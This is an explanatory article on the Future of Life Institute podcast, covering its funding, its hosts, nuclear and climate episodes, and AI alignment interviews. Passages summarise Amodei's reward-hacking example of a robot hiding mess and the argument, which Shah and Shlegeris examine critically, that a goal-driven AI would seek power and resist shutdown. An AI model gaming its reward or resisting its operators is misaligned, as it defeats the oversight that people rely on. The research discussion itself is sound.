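# The Future of Life Institute podcast, from existential risk to AI policy

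## The Future of Life Institute, its podcast and its hosts

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit organisation that campaigns on dangers from powerful technology, above all artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2015 it has also published an interview programme, the Future of Life Institute Podcast, whose guests have included climate scientists, a Buddhist teacher and the founders of an AI company. FLI asks governments to restrict certain kinds of AI, and its staff interview people about what governments should do. A listener may therefore wonder whether the host of a given episode wants to learn something or to persuade the audience of a view the institute already holds.

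### Founders and activities

Five people founded FLI in March 2014: Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at MIT; Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Viktoriya Krakovna, an AI researcher who went on to work at DeepMind; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, a researcher at Tufts University. The same five still made up the board in 2024, with Tegmark as president and Aguirre as executive director, according to the tax filings compiled on ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* page. By May 2026, FLI's podcast episode notes on Castbox's *Future of Life Institute Podcast* page described Aguirre as its chief executive.

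FLI describes its work as grants, public outreach, and advocacy within the United Nations, the US government and the institutions of the European Union, in a description reprinted in Play Podcasts' directory entry for the *Future of Life Institute Podcast*. Its outreach includes conferences, one of which produced the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, and *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision for each attack. At the UN, FLI has pressed for a treaty on such weapons. It successfully argued that the EU's AI Act should cover general-purpose systems such as GPT-4, and in October 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, invited it to present its views on regulation to a group of senators. It is best known for public appeals: the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest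 AI systems, the Statement on Superintelligence in 2025 and the Pro-Human AI Declaration in 2026.

The Future of Life Institute states its position openly, and a short version appears even on its *Past Volunteers* page. It opposes AI that poses large-scale risks to humanity, including by concentrating power, and it believes companies are developing the most advanced AI in an unsafe and unaccountable way. A podcast episode that leaves a listener with those two beliefs has, among other things, conveyed the institute's message.

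### The money

In 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) $10 million, its first large donation, for what FLI describes on its *Finances* page as the world's first academic grant programme in AI safety. FLI awarded $7 million to 37 research projects in the first round. The gift seems to have arrived in instalments, since FLI reported only $2.1 million in contributions for 2015 and about $12.8 million from all donors over the five years to 2019. FLI was still small in 2019, the podcast's busiest year, when it spent $1.3 million in total, according to ProPublica. It reported no salaries before 2021.

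In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, donated cryptocurrency that InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute* profile puts at $665.8 million. FLI calls the gift unconditional and gives no amount on its finances page. It reported $670.5 million in contributions for that year, which supports the usual figure as a valuation, but that figure overstates what FLI could spend. The institute reported losses of $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021 and another $90 million in 2022, presumably because the coins lost value before it could sell them.

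Most of what remained soon left the institute's own accounts. Its expenses in 2022 were $379 million, including about $2 million in salaries, and its net assets fell from $537 million to under $12 million. ProPublica does not list the recipients. FLI still says that it is funded partly by an endowment from Buterin's gift, but the charity itself held only $5.1 million in net assets at the end of 2024, so some related body probably holds the endowment. Tegmark's 2024 pay of $457,840, which came entirely from a related organisation, also suggests this. So does the gap between the $21.1 million in contributions that FLI reported for 2024 and the $85,000 that an earlier version of its *Finances* page gave as that year's income from individual and new donors.

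FLI now refuses donations from large technology companies and from anyone trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work). It names Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI among the companies it turns away, and it takes no government money. FLI says Buterin has no role in its decisions. Tallinn, however, has been both a donor and a director from the beginning. FLI used to name him as the one exception to its rule that donors do not influence its positions. It now says he makes decisions as one of five directors, all under the same conflict-of-interest policy.

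In 2025 FLI spent $46.2 million, of which $26.7 million went to charities as grants. It spent $5.8 million on media and outreach, more than the $5 million it paid its own staff, though its accounts include no separate figure for the podcast. No AI company can pressure the host by withdrawing money, but the show depends on a single institution with a declared position and has no outside funder who might object if interviews turned into promotion.

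### Four terms

*Existential risk* means a risk of human extinction, or of permanently destroying humanity's potential. A lasting worldwide tyranny would therefore count even if people survived it, but a war that killed millions would not if civilisation recovered. People on the show often disagree about whether a given danger qualifies. According to Play Podcasts, Ariel Conn, one of the show's early hosts, devoted an August 2019 episode to whether the climate crisis is an existential risk, with Simon Beard and Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

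*AI alignment* is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers or users intend. Outer alignment means training a system on an objective that includes everything people care about, since a powerful system will push whatever is left out to extremes. Inner alignment means ensuring that the trained system actually pursues that objective. Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained the distinction on the podcast in July 2020. People also disagree about values, so somebody has to choose which goals to align a system with, and engineers can't settle that alone. Iason Gabriel, a researcher at DeepMind, discussed this choice in his interview that September. Play Podcasts lists both episodes.

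*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds people at essentially all cognitive tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not superintelligent, because it can do nothing else. Superintelligence would make the alignment problem more serious, because people can correct or switch off a weak system with the wrong goals but may be unable to do either with one that out-thinks them. Nobody has built such a system. Much of the dispute over FLI's campaigns concerns how soon anyone could and whether anyone should be allowed to try.

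*AI governance* covers the laws, treaties, standards and company rules that steer how AI is built and used. In his April 2023 interview, for example, Lennart Heim discussed whether governments could monitor, restrict or subsidise the computing hardware on which companies train large systems, and what might go wrong if they did. Discussing governance is not in itself advocacy, since a conversation can focus on a rule's drawbacks. A conversation about the nature of mind can also rest entirely on the institute's assumptions, so an episode's subject is poor evidence of whether it carries a message.

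### Hosts and series

FLI has run the podcast partly as a continuous interview show and partly as limited series. It lists three of these series, which it calls "sequences", and the table below gives their dates and episode counts. The list does not include *ProHuman*, which FLI made with the magazine *Foreign Policy* in 2026.

| Dates | Host | Programme | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early years to at least autumn 2019 | Ariel Conn | Monthly FLI podcast | – |
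| 2018–2020 | Lucas Perry | AI Alignment Podcast | 29 |
| September–November 2019 | Ariel Conn | Not Cool (climate change) | 27 |
| After Conn, to March 2022 | Lucas Perry | Main interview show | – |
| From 6 October 2022 | Gus Docker | Main interview show | – |
| January 2023 | Emilia Javorsky, as guest host | Two episodes on AI drug discovery | 2 |
| September–October 2023 | FLI's list names no host | Imagine A World | 8 |

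Conn and Perry overlapped as hosts for a time. In August 2019 each made an episode about AI in China, two weeks apart. Perry interviewed Jeffrey Ding, who studied Chinese AI strategy at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Conn interviewed Helen Toner and Elsa Kania of Georgetown University. They also appear together in an undated conversation about nuclear deterrence that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) has posted. Conn was still presenting *Not Cool* in September 2019. FLI last used the label "AI Alignment Podcast" for an interview of 16 September 2020 with the researcher Andrew Critch, and then used a single name for all its episodes. Perry had taken over the main show by then or soon after, though FLI's series list does not date the change.

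The next handover is easier to date. Perry's last interview, with Daniela and Dario Amodei about their new company Anthropic, came out on 4 March 2022, and Play Podcasts lists no more episodes for seven months. On 6 October, in the Future of Life Institute's *Philip Reiner on Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2022), Docker introduced himself as the new host. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI October 2022 Newsletter* (2022), sent that November, announced a relaunch of the podcast. The same newsletter led with FLI's open letter against reckless nuclear escalation, and Docker's first three guests all spoke about nuclear weapons. The war in Ukraine would explain the choice of subject without any editorial plan, but the podcast overlapped with FLI's campaigning from Docker's first month.

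Docker studied philosophy and computer science at the University of Copenhagen. According to his Future of Life Institute staff biography, he is active in Effective Altruism Denmark. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good. In late August 2026, the institute's *Gus Docker* profile still listed him as the podcast's host and director. Others have occasionally hosted. Javorsky, who runs the institute's Futures Program, interviewed the drug researcher Sean Ekins twice as guest host, and a February 2026 episode was taken from another podcast, *The Cognitive Revolution*, hosted by Nathan Labenz.

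### Size and audience

Play Podcasts counted 269 episodes in June 2026, about 310 hours of audio, with a median length of an hour and five minutes. The busiest year was 2019, with 55 episodes, nearly half of them from *Not Cool*, whose episodes were about as long as a daily news podcast's. Castbox showed 267 episodes just before the last two appeared, so the directories agree. The Future of Life Institute's main website is less reliable for counting episodes because its archive skips from 3 October to 12 December 2025, a period in which Play Podcasts lists three more interviews. On the show's separate site, the institute promises a conversation each week, but it had released 15 episodes in 2026 by 12 June, about one every eleven days.

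The size of the podcast's audience is much harder to determine. Castbox lists 1,017 subscribers and 41,900 plays for the show, but these figures cover only that app's users. They give no basis for estimating listeners on Apple, Spotify and YouTube, where FLI also distributes the podcast. FLI reports that its newsletter, which covers the institute's work, grew from over 24,000 subscribers in November 2022 to more than 70,000 in its most recent figures, but it is unclear how many of them listen to the podcast.

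### Five tests for inquiry and messaging

FLI places the podcast within a mission that includes policy advocacy, and it also promises listeners nuanced discussion. An organisation can campaign openly and still host real argument, and declaring its position can even help listeners allow for its bias. To judge a particular interview or series, it helps to ask who the guests are, whether the host challenges them, whether opponents appear, whether FLI discloses its interest, and what it asks listeners to do.

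Guests are the first thing to consider because a host can only draw out views that someone in the conversation holds. The clearest sign of messaging is an affiliated guest, meaning one who works for, co-founded, advises or is funded by FLI, or comes from a body that FLI created. In October 2021 Tegmark and two members of the grants team used an episode to announce a $25 million grants programme, and in February 2022 Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova explained the rules and prizes of FLI's Worldbuilding Contest. Both episodes served as announcements and were useful to applicants. Affiliation is weaker evidence of messaging when the guest has an argument to make, since an affiliated guest may disagree with FLI and an outsider may fully agree with it.

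How closely a host questions guests matters because listeners can learn more from a sympathetic guest who is pressed than from a hostile guest who is not. Chapter titles offer some clues. Docker's 2022 conversations include a chapter on how the forecaster Ajeya Cotra could be wrong about the future, and another on scepticism about nuclear winter, with the climate scientist Alan Robock. These titles show only that the questions came up. Checking whether the host followed up a thin answer requires the recording or transcript.

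An opponent here is a guest who rejects FLI's position on the topic under discussion, and whether a guest counts as one can depend on the date of the interview. When Perry interviewed the Amodeis in 2022, Anthropic presented itself as a safety company, and they discussed how its research fitted into a race towards more powerful AI. FLI now lists Anthropic among the companies whose money it will not take. Robin Hanson, an economist who has long doubted the case for urgent alarm about AI, is a clearer example. Docker hosted him for two episodes in November 2022, one of them on AI. A shortage of opponents is harder to interpret than their presence, because some may have declined to appear.

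The podcast carries the institute's name, so listeners know who publishes it. Disclosure still matters when a guest's employer has received FLI money or the topic is also the subject of an FLI campaign. In May 2019 the notes to one of Conn's interviews rightly disclosed a tie to FLI, describing Francesca Rossi of IBM as a board member. But FLI's tax filing for that year does not list her as a director, so the notes may have meant an advisory board, and listeners could not have told how close the tie was.

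Calls to action (requests that listeners sign, donate, apply for a job or write to a lawmaker) differ in how much they require listeners to believe. FLI advertised for a podcast producer in its July 2021 episode notes, and someone could apply without accepting any view about AI. Writing to a legislator to support a ban means acting on a contested conclusion. Donation appeals fall in between. In 2020 FLI began telling listeners in its episode notes that "contributions like yours make these conversations possible". It kept that wording until March 2022, although it had received more than $670 million in contributions during 2021.

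## Ariel Conn's interviews and the climate series, 2015–2019

In the podcast's first episode, Ariel Conn asked Seth Baum, who headed a think tank called the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, what chance the new Paris agreement on climate change had of working. They spoke on 18 December 2015, six days after the talks ended, and FLI released the conversation four days later (Future of Life Institute, *Climate interview with Seth Baum*, 2015). In an accompanying article, *Were the Paris Climate Talks a Success?*, Conn (2015) complained that the text was full of suggesting and urging and contained no commitments, and asked why it should achieve more than the twenty annual meetings before it. Baum thought it was about as good as anyone was going to get, because the US Senate would probably never find the 67 votes to ratify a binding treaty. He saw little difference between 1.9 and 2.1 degrees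 of warming, so he counted any progress towards the target as a small success. He also suspected that giving up fossil fuels would further destabilise the Middle East. Baum assessed the agreement without campaigning for a policy, and Conn's article asked readers only to listen to the interview.

In the second episode, published on 14 January 2016, Conn interviewed David Wright of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group (Future of Life Institute, *Nuclear Interview with David Wright*, 2016). The US primaries were approaching, and Donald Trump had recently seemed not to know what the nuclear triad was (the combination of bombers, land-based missiles and submarines). Wright argued that the United States should keep nuclear weapons only to deter or answer a nuclear attack, a doctrine known as sole purpose. He said the Joint Chiefs of Staff had reported that the country could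 cut its arsenal from about 1,500 weapons to 1,000 and be just as safe. In *The Nuclear Weapons Threat and the Political Campaigns*, Conn (2016) agreed with him and wrote that a real debate among the candidates would most likely lead to a much smaller arsenal.

### Format and purpose

At first FLI posted the recordings on SoundCloud, and in August 2016 Conn still introduced one as coming "from the FLI Audio Files". Episodes were irregular. Judging by the list on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Breakthroughs With Ian Goodfellow And Richard Mallah* page, which seems to leave out Wright's interview, she had made about ten by the time she reviewed the year's progress in AI with Goodfellow and Mallah. Half of the ten concerned treaties or weapons: the Paris agreement, Wright's interview, a UN vote to negotiate a nuclear ban, autonomous weapons, and a conversation about nuclear risk with her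 colleague Lucas Perry. Others covered earthquakes and AI safety. In autumn 2016 she also interviewed the economist Robin Hanson, whom Docker brought back six years later. FLI's own people were the guests at least twice, including in an episode with only the founders and core team.

The early episodes were short by later standards. The transcript of Perry's nuclear conversation is about 2,500 words, or a little over 15 minutes of talk. According to Play Podcasts, Conn's monthly interviews in mid-2019 mostly lasted between 37 and 49 minutes, while Perry's alignment interviews that year usually ran well past an hour.

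In a note printed with *UN Nuclear Weapons Ban with Beatrice Fihn and Susi Snyder* (2017), FLI said it interviewed people who it believed would help inspire discussion and the sharing of ideas, and that their views were not necessarily its own. Some of Conn's episodes fit this description of open inquiry better than others.

Conn hosted the early interviews. She introduces herself in the transcripts and wrote up the first two interviews in the first person. One machine-written summary of the show wrongly names Lex Fridman as an early host, perhaps because he interviewed FLI's co-founder at MIT for *Max Tegmark*, the first episode of the separate Lex Fridman Podcast. FLI's podcast site could cause another error, because it files Conn's 2019 episodes, including *Not Cool Ep 4*, under an author page named "gus", although Gus Docker did not take over until 2022.

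### Dario Amodei on AI safety research

In August 2016 Conn gave most of an episode to Baum, a returning guest, who interviewed Dario Amodei. Amodei had just moved from Google Brain to OpenAI and was lead author on the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. According to FLI's page for the episode, the institute wanted listeners to hear what concerned working researchers, as opposed to the fears in the press.

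Conn's *Transcript* (2016) begins with her own view. She had watched four White House symposia on AI that summer and had heard researchers insist on discussing only short-term issues, then describe problems of control, transparency and bias that would also arise in far more advanced systems. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, had compared long-term worries about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Conn answered, without Ng there to respond, that overpopulation is a real problem and that solving it now would save people from facing it later. Her reply depends on solutions for today's systems carrying over to much more powerful ones, which many of the people Ng was mocking doubted.

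Amodei explained his paper in terms of where things go wrong in building a system. Designers give a machine-learning system an objective function, a formal measure of success such as the share of words a speech recogniser gets right. They may choose the wrong measure, or choose the right one but find it impractical to check constantly, so that the system has to guess. Even with a good measure, the system may do damage because it has not yet learned enough about the world.

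He illustrated the paper's five problems with a cleaning robot:

- **Negative side effects.** A robot that earns points only for moving a box across a room has no reason to avoid knocking over a vase on the way.
- **Reward hacking.** A robot that scores well when it sees no dirt could close its eyes or push the mess into a closet.
- **Scalable oversight.** A robot that asks the owner about every object is useless, so it has to learn which things are rubbish. Yesterday's concert ticket is, and tomorrow's isn't.
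- **Safe exploration.** A robot trying out new cleaning methods might put a wet mop into an electrical outlet.
- **Distributional shift.** A robot trained on factory floors might use the same harsh chemicals in an office.

Amodei cited a real example of the last problem. Google's photo software had labelled Black people as gorillas, partly because its training data consisted largely of pictures of white people. He thought the software should have detected that the images were unfamiliar and been more cautious about labelling them.

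In the interview, Amodei also disagreed with the people FLI was closest to. He had read Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long warned about AI smarter than humans, and found them thought-provoking. He accepted that extreme scenarios might eventually arise and was glad that someone was thinking about them. But he wanted to work on problems that researchers could test now, because he believed science advances by trying an idea, seeing which part fails and trying again. He called the difference "more tactical" than anything else. He also thought it was fine for a large part of the field to ignore safety, provided that enough other researchers worked on it.

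Baum doubted that training a robot to recognise rubbish was very hard, and he asked Amodei whether anyone had told him to forget safety and build more capable systems. Amodei said nobody had, and that even Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of long-term AI worries, had praised the paper. Baum then suggested that indifference might be the larger obstacle, recalling engineering colleagues who would hear him out and tell him to get back to work.

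Neither man proposed a law. Baum asked early on whom a court should hold liable when software causes harm that its programmers never intended, but the two did not settle the question. Amodei asked for more research, a modest request given how many researchers had welcomed the paper. Conn named the guests' employers but said nothing else about their ties, including whether either had received any of the $7 million in research grants that FLI had announced the year before.

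### Nuclear divestment and the ban treaty

The episode of 20 September 2016 is much closer to campaigning. In the Future of Life Institute's *What Is Our Current Nuclear Risk?* (2016), Conn interviewed Perry, whom she introduced as another member of FLI, about a campaign he was running for the institute. He explained hair-trigger alert, the practice of keeping missiles ready to launch within minutes so that an enemy cannot destroy them in their silos. It leaves a president about twelve minutes to decide whether a warning is real. Perry cited at least 21 known close calls, including a Norwegian scientific rocket that put Russian nuclear forces on full alert in 1995. He argued that the United States could take its silo missiles off alert without weakening deterrence, because submarines and bombers could retaliate hours or days later. He said that deterrence requires between 300 and 1,000 weapons,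 and that the world had about 15,700.

Conn asked whether people were worrying about nuclear war unnecessarily, and how selling shares in weapons companies could matter when governments pay for the weapons. Perry answered that divestment was mainly meant to create stigma, as with tobacco and apartheid South Africa, because public disapproval eventually makes a practice politically impossible.

Conn did not question some of Perry's numbers. Perry said that a war with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs would put 5 million tons of smoke into the stratosphere and cool the planet by 1.25 degrees Celsius, while a war with 2,000 American and Russian weapons would produce 510 million tons and cool it by 4 degrees. The second war would produce roughly a hundred times the smoke but only about three times the cooling. That difference needs explaining, and he may have misread a figure. Conn went on to ask how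 long the effects would last. Perry also credited the campaign with helping Cambridge, Massachusetts, to divest $1 billion, which is probably the size of the city's pension fund, not the amount it had invested in weapons makers.

Conn disclosed to listeners that she and Perry both belonged to the institute. The episode ended with an appeal to email Perry about divesting and to try FLI's new web tool for checking investments. Nobody on the programme defended the existing nuclear posture.

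Five months later Conn interviewed two campaigners for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. Beatrice Fihn directed the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of about 450 organisations, and Susi Snyder ran the nuclear disarmament programme at PAX, a Dutch peace group. UN negotiations on the treaty were to begin in March 2017, and Conn asked what a ban could achieve if the United States and Russia refused to join. The interview lasted 41 minutes, according to the Future of Life Institute podcast listing.

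Snyder answered that a treaty would work by cutting off finance. Most nuclear states pay private contractors to modernise their arsenals, and those contractors need banks. If a treaty forbade helping to make the weapons, banks based in member countries would stop lending, regardless of what the United States or Russia did. Fihn pointed to precedents. The United States never signed the treaty on landmines but largely complied with it outside Korea, and the American company Textron had announced that it would stop making cluster munitions, partly because it had trouble finding finance. These cases support the claim that a treaty can affect states outside it, but they are weaker evidence about nuclear weapons, because nuclear states rely on them for much of their defence and could pay for them directly if the banks withdrew.

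Conn also asked what her guests said to people who think the weapons are still necessary. Snyder said that she asks them when it would be legitimate to destroy a city, and that nobody had given her an answer. But the usual answer is deterrence, which Perry had explained on the same podcast the previous September. Fihn did address deterrence, arguing that a threat works only if the state making it is prepared to carry it out, so keeping the weapons forever means that someone will eventually use them. That is a serious argument, but listeners heard no reply from a defender of deterrence, and Conn did not offer one herself.

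FLI shared its guests' support for the treaty, but this became clear only near the end, when Snyder thanked the institute for "working together to get their prohibition". Conn's introduction had not mentioned any joint work, and the note on FLI's page said only that guests' views were not necessarily its own. The guests asked listeners to donate, write to their foreign ministers and tell their banks and pension funds to divest. Conn then repeated the campaign's web addresses, and FLI ended the transcript by telling readers where they could learn how to press their governments for the ban.

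### Policy in the monthly interviews

Conn returned to the nuclear weapons ban in *Banning Nuclear and Autonomous Weapons with Richard Moyes and Miriam Struyk*, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) dated 7 July 2017, the day states adopted the ban treaty at the UN. Both guests had worked on earlier weapons bans, and Moyes had helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In 2018 she discussed a study of 60 historical incidents that could have escalated to nuclear war, and FLI listed how researchers could help craft better policy among the episode's topics. In June 2019, when officials in Washington were accusing Russia and China of preparing secret nuclear tests, Jeffrey Lewis and Alex Bell explained on the show why ratifying the treaty against such tests would serve American interests, according to Play Podcasts.

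The podcast covered policy from the beginning, contrary to the usual account that it moved from philosophy to policy. Conn's interviews often returned to treaties and arsenals, and the long philosophical conversations came with Perry's alignment series from 2018. The interviews included few proposals to regulate AI, apart from autonomous weapons, and Amodei wanted research instead. In May 2019, Ashley Llorens of Johns Hopkins and Francesca Rossi of IBM discussed how to build AI around people's hopes for the future. Helen Toner and Elsa Kania came closer to AI policy that August, when their topics included the regulation of technological collaboration between China and the United States.

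### Why FLI made a climate series

FLI released the first episodes of *Not Cool*, a series of 26 interviews on climate change, on 3 September 2019. FLI now works mainly on AI, but climate was then part of its stated remit. The description in its podcast feed, reprinted by Play Podcasts, lists climate change alongside AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons as the risks it focuses on. The podcast had begun with the Paris agreement, and Conn had already made two climate episodes in 2019. For Earth Day she interviewed Fran Moore and Nick Obradovich about effects that people rarely connect with warming, including changes in sleep, public safety and voting. In August she spoke with Beard and Belfield, who thought climate change might be worth studying as an existential threat despite the many unknowns, according to *FLI Podcast* (2019), a notice from their Cambridge centre, CSER.

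The institute's public reason for the series was that climate change differs from the other dangers on its list. The Future of Life Institute's *Not Cool Prologue* (2019) told listeners that nobody needs an advanced degree or a government post to start cutting their own emissions, and that the solutions in news reports remained vague. Conn later gave a more personal reason, saying that the news had overwhelmed her in the spring of 2019, especially the UN climate panel's warning that countries would have to make enormous changes by 2030 to keep warming under 1.5 degrees. She planned to talk to five or six scientists in May and release an episode a week over the summer. By late November she had interviewed 31 experts, she said in the Future of Life Institute's *Not Cool Epilogue* (2019). She counted 26 episodes, while FLI counts 27, probably because it includes either the prologue or the epilogue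 but not both.

The series seems to have grown out of one employee's alarm, in a year when the podcast had room for it. Nothing in this history suggests that FLI designed it to support one of its own campaigns.

### Causes, impacts and remedies

FLI describes *Not Cool* as a series on the causes and impacts of climate change and the action it calls for. Conn covered these topics out of order, starting with misinformation, then moving to the basic science and reaching adaptation by the fourth episode. The table groups the first eleven interviews and two later ones by main subject.

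| Main subject | Episode | Guest | What the conversation covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and climate science | 2 | Joanna Haigh, atmospheric physicist | History of the science; how to tell human warming from natural variation |
| | 3 | Tim Lenton, University of Exeter | Tipping points and their warning signs |
| Impacts | 7 | Lindsay Getschel, security researcher | Migration, economic damage, the UN's role |
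| | 10 | Stephanie Herring | Extreme events |
| | 11 | Jakob Zscheischler | Extreme events that combine |
| Remedies | 4 | Jessica Troni, UN Environment | Adapting to warming that has already begun |
| | 5 | Ken Caldeira, Carnegie Institution | Replacing fossil energy and planning under uncertainty |
| | 6 | Alan Robock, climate scientist | Geoengineering |
| | 8 | Suzanne Jones, mayor of Boulder, Colorado | Local, state and federal policy |
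| | 15 | Astrid Caldas, Union of Concerned Scientists | Fairness in adaptation |
| | 25 | Mario Molina, Protect Our Winters | Activism and corporate responsibility |
| Public understanding | 1 | John Cook, psychologist | Denial, misinformation and "climate silence" |
| | 9 | Andrew Revkin, journalist | Communicating the science |

Interviews about remedies make up the largest group, but policy also came up in interviews about the science. Lenton explained tipping points, at which a gradual change pushes something like an ice sheet into a new state that is hard to reverse, and then discussed which policies were most urgent. Zscheischler studied droughts, heatwaves and other events that do more damage together than separately, and the Future of Life Institute's notes for his interview end with policy measures. Robock discussed geoengineering, including reflecting sunlight to cool the planet.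 One of its risks is the termination problem. If a government cooled the planet this way for decades and then stopped, the warming it had been masking would arrive quickly.

The guests shared a cause, but some held different views on what to do, which makes the series more valuable as inquiry. Cook's interview covered how to talk to people who deny climate change, while Caldeira explained why arguing with them isn't useful. The prologue had recommended changes in lifestyle, but Caldeira stressed changes to energy systems, infrastructure and political power. According to Play Podcasts, Molina argued for holding corporations responsible before individuals.

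Cook and Haigh discussed denial as a historical subject, but none of the first eleven guests argued against cutting emissions quickly. Leaving out people who dispute the basic science is easy to defend. An economist who thought that rapid cuts would cost more than they saved would have been a more useful opponent, because the series spent so much time on remedies. The interviews also left little time to press guests. The notes to Jones's 37-minute interview list twelve topics, from the Paris agreement to carbon farming. The notes to Troni's interview highlight her remark that between 500 and 700 million people might have to migrate by 2050. She reported this as an existing estimate, and the Future of Life Institute printed it without other estimates for comparison.

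Most of the guests were scientists or officials from outside FLI. Caldas came from the same organisation as Wright, who appeared in 2016. Jones and Molina were activists, as their episode notes made clear. FLI had less to disclose here than in its coverage of the nuclear ban, on which it had worked with its guests.

### What Conn concluded

In the epilogue, published on 27 November, Conn said that the problems were bad but solvable. She argued that technical alternatives already existed for most uses of fossil fuels, but that governments lacked the political will to adopt them. She made exceptions for construction and flying, whose emissions nobody yet knew how to eliminate.

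Then she listed her own plans. She would vote in 2020, move her money out of a credit union that supported the fossil fuel industry, eat less meat, and buy an electric bike because she couldn't afford an electric car. She still expected to fly for work, so she would pay for carbon offsets and look for ways to travel less. Her house already ran on wind power and her town collected compost, but she pointed out that she had these options only because of town and utility policies, which qualifies the prologue's message about individual choice.

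The Future of Life Institute (FLI) transcript closes with a request to like, share and review the episodes, on the ground that this was still valuable to FLI. Conn did not ask listeners to copy her pledges, donate to a campaign or write to a politician. Among the topics she had not reached, she mentioned feedback loops, animal agriculture and "how to shape climate policy". Her guests had recommended many policies, so she presumably meant the harder question of how to get governments to pass them. She hoped to return to the unanswered questions, though probably in other formats. FLI has not made a second climate series.

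## Lucas Perry's interviews on AI alignment and philosophy, 2018–2021

Lucas Perry, who had run FLI's nuclear divestment campaign, started a second, much narrower programme, the AI Alignment Podcast, while Conn was still interviewing disarmament campaigners and climate scientists. In 2019 he devoted two episodes to an overview of the field with Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. Perry explained at the start of *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 1)* that they would cover the organisations doing technical research, their methods and their philosophies.

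Shah had already appeared once, in an interview about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want by watching what they do. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Featured on AI Alignment Podcast* (2018), a short notice from that December, described the interview but mistakenly credited the podcast to the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford. The two institutes' names are easy to mix up, and the series sounded more like a university seminar than the work of a campaigning organisation.

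Perry interviewed William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, about moral uncertainty, the problem of how to act when one isn't sure which moral theory is right. According to the notes to *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, they discussed how confident MacAskill was in different moral theories and how people should design AI given that uncertainty.

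The interviews often ran close to two hours or more. FLI published edited transcripts with timestamps and lists of the works discussed, which let researchers check what a guest had said and argue with it in writing more easily than they could from a recording. When a point needed clarifying, Perry recorded an explanation afterwards and inserted it, introducing himself as "post-podcast Lucas".

### Shah and Shlegeris on flawed arguments

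Shah returned to the podcast on 15 April 2020 for *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*, an episode of about two hours and 20 minutes. Perry's other guest was Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had warned for years that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Both men worked on preventing a catastrophe, but they spent much of the first 40 minutes criticizing arguments that their own field had relied on.

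Shah presented the standard argument for worrying about AI, which drew on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's preferences between outcomes are consistent in a few intuitive ways, they can be represented by a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number. The agent then acts as though it always picks the action with the highest expected utility. Writers on AI risk inferred that a powerful AI would be a maximiser of this kind. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach after a shutdown, so they expected the machine to gather power and resist its operators.

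Shah objected that the theorem rules out almost nothing. He gave the example of a robot that only twitches. It perfectly maximises a utility function that ranks its exact sequence of twitches above every other possible history of the universe, yet it has no use for power. Shlegeris gave the example of someone who walks home by an inefficient route, perhaps because he likes it. Since every possible behaviour fits the theorem, predicting power-seeking requires a further premise, such as that AI systems will have simple goals, and that premise has to be defended. Shah admitted that he had believed the original argument for half a year, and Shlegeris said he had been wrong to find it persuasive.

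Both still thought the worry was sound, for a less formal reason. A program like Google Maps does one job and can't apply what it learns to another. A system that ran a company or made policy would have to keep learning and finding new ways to act, and nobody seems to know how to build such a system without giving it goals. The conversation was frank for a podcast published by an organisation that campaigns on the same danger. Shlegeris complained that Shah was making the early writers on AI risk sound worse than they were, and Shah replied that they had probably had good reasons but had not written them down well.

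The guests were more pessimistic about one proposed remedy, in which an AI would learn all human values and then act on them. They thought a system could learn which films someone likes. But a person's behaviour depends on both what she wants and how well she plans, and an observer sees only the behaviour. If her utility function is *U* and she plans perfectly, she behaves the same way as someone whose utility function is −*U* and who always picks the option she values least. Observation alone can't distinguish the two, so a designer has to assume something about how people plan. Shah compared this to the is–ought problem in philosophy, because facts about what people do imply nothing about what a machine ought to do without an assumption connecting them.

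Shlegeris preferred to rely on a system's ability to predict what people would say about moral questions, but he also described the weaknesses of this approach. Someone judging a city plan may not be able to picture the city, and may answer differently if the planner rewords the question. A system that searched for the plan people would like most could therefore choose a bad one.

Perry mostly asked for definitions and restated the arguments to check that he had understood them. When he summed up the problem with the theorem, Shah told him he had it exactly right. He also asked whether looking inside the brain would solve the problem of inferring values, and Shah explained that facts about neurons also need a connecting assumption. Later Perry suggested that machines should at least manage a rough version of good behaviour, since people manage it without solving philosophy, but Shlegeris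 told him this argument didn't make sense. Perry questioned his guests as a student would, which was probably more useful than a debate for listeners new to the subject.

### Hubinger on training and Gabriel on values

In July 2020 Perry interviewed Evan Hubinger, also of MIRI, about outer and inner alignment. In his introduction to the episode, *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI*, Perry says they discuss Hubinger's work on "learned optimization", in which training produces a program that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, and his comparison of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI.

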